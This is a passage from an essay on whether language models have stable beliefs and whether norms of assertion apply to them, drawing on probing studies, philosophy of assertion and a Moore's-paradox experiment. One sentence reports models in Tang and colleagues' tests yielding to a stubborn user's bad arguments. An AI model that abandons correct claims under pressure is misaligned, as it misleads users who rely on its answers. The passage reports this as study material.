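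The experiment with challenges is the best evidence that the measure captures something about the models, because it compares the scores with behaviour that was not used to calculate them. It suggests that a model's beliefs can differ in how settled they are even when they appear equally strong. But it does not test whether the internal signals for a claim and its negation agree when the model's stated verdicts conflict.

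### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether a representation inside a model is enough like a belief to count as one. For *accuracy*, the representation must be mostly right about claims the model can be expected to get right. For *coherence*, it must be logically consistent, give the same result for equivalent wordings, and work for combined claims such as "p and q". For *uniformity*, the same method of reading it must work across subjects. For *use*, the model must use it to produce its output.

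| Criterion | The isolated judgment (Jang and colleagues) | Graded stability (Dies and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fairly good: an AUROC of about 0.80 when the question is negated | Expected to some extent, because the probes learned from truth labels |
| Coherence | Good across negated questions, but untested on combined claims | Approximate: typical adjustments of 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points would make the probabilities coherent |
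| Uniformity | Partial: corrections for negation carried over between tasks, but each benchmark had its own probe | Weak: each subject had its own probes and threshold |
| Use | Partial: altering activations along the original probe's direction changed some verdicts | Indirect: stability went with resistance to challenges, but the study did not alter the activations |

Dies and colleagues found that "x and P" and "P and x" got different probabilities under their second method. Herrmann and Levinstein use almost the same example to explain what coherence rules out, since the order of two claims joined by "and" shouldn't affect whether someone believes them.

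Jang and colleagues' evidence that the model uses the judgment their probe detects comes from pushing activations along the probe's direction in an intermediate layer. When the model answered yes or no, the share of "correct" verdicts was 9.3 percentage points higher under the strongest push towards "right" than under the strongest push towards "wrong". Random directions had almost no effect. But the researchers used the probe from before the correction, and they leave altering judgment and expression separately to future work, so it remains possible that a model carries the isolated judgment without relying on it.

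By these standards, the case for calling the isolated judgment belief-like is stronger, mainly because the judgment persists under conditions that were not used to develop the method. Neither study satisfies all four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also stay stable over time, and they note that accuracy can be checked only on settled facts. Using a probe on a contested question, such as whether people have free will, means assuming that what worked for capital cities also works there.

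A tester who has access to a model's activations can use these methods to investigate a stable contradiction. The tester trains a probe on the model's verdicts about other claims, removes the directions that change with the wording, and reads the activations for both p and not-p. If both readings favour the same side of the question, the model has probably expressed one judgment badly. If they favour opposite sides, the model's judgments may themselves conflict, and if they fall near the middle, the model may have no settled judgment. An AUROC describes a whole set of items, so before interpreting a single pair, the tester needs to measure how often the probe misclassifies individual pairs that the model answers coherently.

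## Whether norms of assertion apply to a system without stable beliefs

If a tour guide tells one visitor that a bridge opened before 1900 and tells another that it did not, the visitors can fairly object that the guide should not have said both. Philosophers call the rules behind such objections norms of assertion. A language model can give the same two answers even when a probe detects no settled judgment behind either. Whether it makes sense to object to the model's answers in the same way depends on what these norms require and whether they apply to a model at all.

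### What the norms require

Most proposed norms of assertion have the form "one must assert p only if p has a certain property". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* surveys the disagreement about the property. Timothy Williamson holds that the speaker must know p, while Kent Bach asks only that the speaker believe it. Jennifer Lackey requires that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe p, even if the speaker does not believe it. Robert Brandom starts from what an assertion does, which in his view is to commit the speaker to defending the claim against legitimate challenges and to authorise listeners to claim whatever follows from it.

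Suppose a speaker asserts both p ("The bridge opened before 1900") and not-p. One of the two claims is false, and nobody can know something false, so at least one of the assertions breaks the knowledge norm. The more lenient belief norm allows a confused speaker who believes both claims to assert both. The fault then lies in the beliefs, and defenders of the belief norm usually add that belief has a stricter norm of its own.

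Whether a speaker who asserts both p and not-p breaks the justification norm depends on the speaker's evidence. The same evidence can't ordinarily make it reasonable to believe both, so a speaker who asserts both on the same evidence breaks the norm at least once. But if a model reads a newspaper cutting that gives 1898 in one conversation and a register that gives 1901 in another, both answers may be reasonable.

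On Brandom's account, a speaker who asserts both p and not-p is responsible for defending both claims but can't succeed at both. Listeners also gain permission to assert whatever follows from them. In classical logic, p and not-p together entail everything, so this permission is useless until the speaker withdraws one of the two claims.

The norms differ more sharply for a speaker without beliefs. In the table below, we assume that the norms apply to such a speaker and that knowing something requires believing it.

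| Norm | A model without beliefs that asserts only p | A model without beliefs that asserts p and not-p |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Breaks the norm | Breaks it twice |
| Belief | Breaks the norm | Breaks it twice |
| Justification | Complies if its evidence supports p | Breaks it at least once if the evidence is the same |
| Commitment | Complies if it can defend or withdraw p | Can't defend both claims |

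Under the knowledge and belief norms, everything a model without stable beliefs asserts is improper, so its contradictions are no more improper than its other assertions. Only the justification and commitment accounts can distinguish its coherent answers from its incoherent ones.

Later experiments on how people judge assertions favour a justification norm, but the experiments don't settle which norm is right. In 2013, John Turri told participants about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches. Most said that she should not tell a guest she owns one, which suggests that assertions must be true. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out that Maria knew the inventory was sometimes wrong. When they changed this detail and asked whether she was permitted to say she owned the watch, most answers fitted a norm that allows reasonable mistakes. Markus Kneer found similar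 results, and also that people don't accept a hunch as sufficient grounds for an assertion, which counts against the belief norm. These studies concerned human speakers, and the dispute is unfinished, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Must a speaker have beliefs?

The argument for exempting language models has three steps:

1. Norms of assertion apply only to speakers who have beliefs.
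2. Language models have no stable beliefs.
3. So norms of assertion do not apply to language models.

The second step is too weak to support the conclusion. A guide who changes his mind about the bridge every hour has no stable belief about it, but he can still assert something he doesn't believe at that moment. The conclusion requires that models have no beliefs at all, or can't form them, and the evidence from probes doesn't establish that. In some models, researchers found a judgment that persisted when the wording changed, though it did not meet every criterion for a belief.

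The first step also needs care, because liars assert things they don't believe. Williams and Bayne therefore consider the more plausible requirement that a speaker be *able* to believe or disbelieve what it says. They also describe a similar requirement for intentions. Ants that happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would assert nothing, because they would not have intended to produce speech.

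Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have the right ones. If so, a model that writes "The bridge did not open before 1900" has not negated anything, and it has no position to test. But someone who reads the sentence as ordinary English and believes it will still have a belief that conflicts with the claim that the bridge opened before 1900.

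Lackey's account challenges the first step. In one of her examples, Stella, a teacher, believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence favours evolution. When Stella tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, Lackey considers the assertion proper, although Stella doesn't believe it. The example shows that an assertion can be proper without the matching belief. It doesn't show that a speaker needs no beliefs at all, since Stella has many others. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, note a further condition on Lackey's account: the speaker must make the assertion at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. A model that produced the right date by chance would not meet this condition.

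Something can break a norm only if the norm applies to it. A chess player who moves a rook diagonally breaks a rule, but a cat that knocks the rook onto the same square does not. The norm that one should assert only what one believes doesn't settle whether a model without beliefs is more like the player or the cat, so anyone who wants to exempt models needs a separate account of what the norm applies to.

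### Commitments and who answers for them

One reply to the argument is that coherence concerns what speakers publicly commit themselves to, whatever they believe. Hamblin's commitment stores already work this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two ideas of commitment. The first, which goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, is that a speaker accepts blame if the claim proves false. Someone who asserts both p and not-p will therefore deserve blame for one of them, unless they have a good excuse. The second is that a speaker takes on duties such as defending the claim or withdrawing it. Michael Rescorla thinks that only duties of this second kind exist. On his view, a model that asserts p and not-p has done nothing improper until somebody challenges it.

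Chatbots can at least behave as if they were defending and withdrawing claims. Williams and Bayne say that advanced ones do this impressively well, though far from perfectly. But models in Tang and colleagues' tests often gave way to a stubborn user's bad arguments, and a speaker who does that isn't meeting a duty to defend the claim.

Critics reply that a model can't owe anyone a defence, because nobody can hold it to account. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while one trained further to give correct answers may meet it but fails the second.

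According to Williams and Bayne, a speaker meets the second requirement only if listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet the first two conditions, since users learn how reliable a chatbot is and human ratings shape its training. They illustrate the third with a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough users report wrong readings, but is not harmed by a bad reputation. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests that a bad reputation could damage.

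In the talk *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) argues that language models do not assert, because assertion requires a person who can suffer the consequences of a broken commitment, and language models are not persons. He considers several remedies and finds them inadequate. If users abandon a bad model or its developer retrains it, this gives "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". Making the chatbot a legal person would still require a human being to take responsibility. If the chatbot cites a source for every claim, each citation is another claim that may be wrong.

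Schlangen also holds that a commitment isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences. This seems too strong if it applies to each occasion. A dying witness who says when the bridge opened will never face consequences, but has surely asserted something. Requiring that the speaker be the *kind* of thing others can sanction avoids this problem, because the witness is that kind of speaker. The remaining dispute is whether sanctions must hurt the speaker or need only change its behaviour. The thermometer and current chatbots probably both fail the first requirement but may both meet the second, which many people will see as a reason to reject the second.

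Critics who deny that norms of assertion apply to a language model have shown at most that the model has no obligation to defend its answers. Those answers can still conflict, as the readings of a faulty instrument can.

### Could someone else be the speaker?

If the model can't answer for a claim, perhaps a person or company can. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. Her father is responsible for what she says. Philosophers call this proxy speech, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their behalf.

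Suppose a museum's chatbot, Ada, tells one visitor that the bridge opened in 1898 and another that it opened in 1899. The museum can find out the date, answer complaints and lose its visitors' trust, so all four norms apply to the museum. If Ada took both dates from text the museum supplied, it is natural to say that the museum asserted both. The museum's position then contains the conflict, even though Ada gave the dates in separate conversations.

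The case is much weaker if Ada made up the second date, because nobody at the museum decided to tell visitors 1899. It is even weaker for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer may never have considered the bridge. Williams and Bayne raise this problem for the proxy view. A proxy normally speaks for someone identifiable, like the father, but it is often hard to say whom a chatbot speaks for.

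In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr adds that a speaker owes the truth of an assertion to particular listeners. In one example, an assistant tells a user that a film starts at 8 pm, the user complains that it didn't, and the assistant apologises. The user is looking for someone who owes *them* an explanation. Löhr argues that the chatbot seems the right target for the complaint but can't bear the responsibility, and that its owner can't take it on as the person the chatbot speaks for. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, which leaves people without words to describe these exchanges, or people need a broader notion of responsibility. He prefers the second option.

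A broader notion would have to explain what the user could demand from the chatbot. The chatbot loses nothing by apologizing, and it may give the wrong time again in a later conversation. A right to compensation from the company would be more useful, but it would be based on the answer being a defective product, which doesn't require the chatbot to be a speaker.

### An argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that machines make assertions, for a reason that doesn't depend on whether they have beliefs. He first explains that supporters could answer the objection that models lack beliefs by calling the models' statements "quasi-assertions" and arguing that people learn from them in the same way as from human assertions. If an airport employee announces a delay and a computer later makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker,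 passengers seem to learn about the delay in the same way both times.

Almotahari thinks that this similarity is superficial. When people share knowledge by assertion, the speaker takes the listener's aims in the conversation into account and tries to get things right for the listener. He calls this attitude discursive respect. His argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
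2. Current language models are incapable of it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in successful assertions.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So current language models can't make assertions.

Almotahari defends the second premise by looking at what users owe to models. In a joint activity, fairness requires each partner to return the other's respect. Someone who walks off while a friend is in mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is replying owes the chatbot nothing. He concludes that the chatbot was not showing the user any respect.

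That conclusion is open to challenge. Almotahari himself suggests that people owe models no respect because models can't be hurt by a slight. If so, closing the tab may be harmless because the model can't be hurt, even if it does track the user's aims and try to get things right. Almotahari anticipates this objection and replies that a disposition which creates no duty to reciprocate isn't similar enough to discursive respect. But this reply makes the duty part of what he means by respect, and a critic may deny that passing on knowledge requires respect in that sense.

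He also accepts that models may have knowledge of the world. If his argument works, finding stable beliefs inside a model would not show that it can make assertions. He suggests that models share information more as clocks or signalling animals do. If so, their outputs can still conflict, just as two clocks can show different times.

### Borderline and pluralist views

Several philosophers reject a simple yes or no answer to whether norms of assertion apply to chatbots. Williams and Bayne treat chatbots as "proto-asserters", a category they base on how children develop the ability to assert. When a small child says both that the dog is outside and that it isn't, adults correct the child and expect consistency to develop, but they don't hold the child fully responsible. The comparison is limited because a child normally grows into a responsible speaker and a chatbot may not.

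Williams and Bayne reject another compromise, fictionalism. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) develops a fictionalist account based on make-believe and connects it with how people gain knowledge from scientific instruments. On such an account, a user who gets two different dates for the bridge has found an inconsistency in a pretended speaker. The inconsistency still matters to anyone who uses the pretence to learn about the real bridge.

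In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili accepts several conceptions of assertion and argues that machine utterances satisfy them to different degrees. This explains why people feel both that chatbots assert and that they don't. A tester who takes this view should state which conception a finding depends on. Under the commitment account, for example, "The model contradicted itself" may mean only that the model's record contains two claims it can't defend together.

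Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that the answer depends on what it takes for a model's sentences to represent the world as human sentences do. It may be enough that people take up and use the sentences, or representation may also require intentions, causal links to the world or suitable functions. Leighton thinks it is clear either way that models can track and adapt to linguistic norms (norm-sensitivity) but lack norm-responsibility, the capacity to own commitments and answer for them.

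### Models and Moore's paradox

A sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be used to test norm-sensitivity. Both halves can be true at once, since it often rains without a given person knowing. Yet asserting the whole sentence is absurd, because asserting the first half presents the speaker as believing it. This absurdity, known as Moore's paradox, disappears when the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

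Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models recognise this. They used 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, together with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning. From each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", they made three sentences:

- a Moorean sentence: "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that";
- a coherent sentence: "The side gate is closed, but that's okay";
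- a contradiction: "The side gate is closed, but it isn't".

The researchers told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement, and asked in five wordings whether what she said made sense. Overall, every model except Haiku with reasoning accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean one less often and the contradiction least often, as people do.

The researchers reworded the second half of the Moorean sentence or inserted material between the halves. No family of models accepted the changed sentence more often, although a few individual models did, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised a bad string of words. The researchers then kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. In the new situation, Robin's teacher had asked her to read the line "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. The table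 shows how much the reading situation changed the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

| What Robin says | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The Moorean sentence, with its first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| The coherent sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The classroom setting made the models somewhat more willing to accept almost anything when they did not reason first. Even so, acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose 25 points more than acceptance of the coherent one when they did not reason, and 47 points more when they did. The models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it.

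### Do the models apply the norm or recall it?

The researchers next tested whether these judgments came from reasoning about the speaker. They used a standard model of communication in which a listener works out a speaker's situation (s) from an utterance (u):

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

P(s) is how likely situation s was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in s is to say u. If a speaker would never say u in s, then S(u | s) is zero, and the listener should rule s out however likely it was at first.

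Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. In one, Robin has checked that a proposition is true, but a feeling makes her believe it is false, like someone who has read a report showing that a glass skywalk is safe but still believes it isn't. The justification norm lets her say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", because her evidence supports the first half. The belief norm forbids that statement and lets her say "The skywalk is not safe".

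The models rated how likely Robin was to say each of four things in every situation. The ratings from Qwen, Gemma and Haiku agreed most with the belief norm. In the situation like the skywalk, nearly every model rated Robin as more likely to say what she believed than what her evidence supported. Several K2 models with reasoning also allowed the Moorean sentence there, as the justification norm does.

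In separate prompts, the models were told what Robin had said and rated how likely she was to be in each situation. These ratings often did not match their choices for her as a speaker. Most Qwen models, all the Gemma models and Haiku had ruled out the Moorean sentence in the skywalk situation, but when told she had said it, they rated that situation as possible. Depending on the model family, this kind of error occurred in 27 to 58 per cent of the situations that should have been ruled out with reasoning, and in 2 to 34 per cent without it. Ratings and choices matched in every situation for only four combinations of model and reasoning setting.

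In 70 per cent of the samples without context, the model stated a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence because of it. Qwen and Haiku named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their samples. In the samples, no model reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. The researchers conclude from this written reasoning that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. They caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, that larger commercial models may behave differently, and that they tested only one form of the paradox, in English.

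The study shows that models can recognise a norm of assertion, but it doesn't show that the norm applies to them. All the questions were about Robin, so a model that predicted she would assert only what she believes was predicting another speaker's behaviour. That isn't evidence that the model asserts only what it believes itself. To test that, researchers would have to compare the model's assertions with some independent measure of its beliefs.

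Even a model that followed the norm perfectly might not be answerable under it. Leighton distinguishes norm-sensitivity, the ability to recognize violations, from norm-responsibility, being liable for them. A football fan who can spot every foul has only norm-sensitivity, since he can't be sent off, whereas a player is responsible for his fouls even if he has never read the rules. The models' choices as speakers don't match their judgments as listeners, but this doesn't show that they are exempt from the norm, since inconsistent people are still responsible for what they assert.

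### Three verdicts on a contradiction

A tester who finds that a model accepts both p and not-p might draw any of three conclusions, which concern different things and need different evidence.

| Verdict | What the tester must establish | How it might read in a report |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is irrational. | One speaker believes both claims at the same time. | "Ada believes that the bridge opened before 1900 and that it did not." |
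| The outputs cannot be relied on together. | The two claims cannot both be true. | "Anyone who trusts both answers will believe something false." |
| The developer has failed a standard it set. | A published standard covers these answers, and the answers fall short of it. | "The company promised consistent dates, and Ada gave conflicting ones in 14 of 100 pairs." |

The first verdict is the hardest to support. Even a person who makes two conflicting assertions may have lied or changed their mind. For a model, the tester would need a stable contradiction, evidence that opposed internal judgments produced the two answers, and a reason to count those judgments as one speaker's beliefs. No study discussed so far provides all three.

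The second verdict requires no norm of assertion and no view about whether models can speak. It holds whether the outputs are full assertions, make-believe or signals like those of a clock. It also matters most to someone deciding which answers to use. But it applies only to the answers that conflict, so a wider warning about the model needs a conflict rate from a representative set of questions.

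The third verdict concerns people, who can make commitments and answer for them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are published standards by which a developer can be judged. A tester should first read the version that was in force when the model answered and check which statements its honesty rules cover. A rule may cover only sincere statements, which offer a claim as the model's own answer, and exclude performative ones, which carry out a request that both sides understand, such as writing one side of a debate. Two contradictory essays do not break such a rule if the user asked for an essay on each side. The tester should also check whether the document makes a promise or describes an aim, because a single lapse may break a promise without showing that the developer has abandoned an aim.

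The wording of the standard can bring back the problem of belief. If a company says that its model will never assert what it believes to be false, a tester can't show a breach without first finding out what the model believes. A promise that the model will not contradict itself within a conversation is much easier to check. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) also avoids belief by proposing that AI outputs should be backed by warrants that people can challenge, rather than by confidence alone. For the bridge, the warrant might be a page from the council's register. A model that gave only answers with such a warrant would answer fewer questions, but a user could check the answers it did give.

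The choice of verdict also affects who has to fix the problem. Leighton warns that if people mistake a model's sensitivity to norms for responsibility, developers and the organisations that use their models may escape blame for the harm they cause. Reporting only that Ada broke her word gives the museum an excuse. If the museum put Ada in charge of answering visitors' questions, the report should also include what the museum promised visitors and whether it checked Ada's answers.
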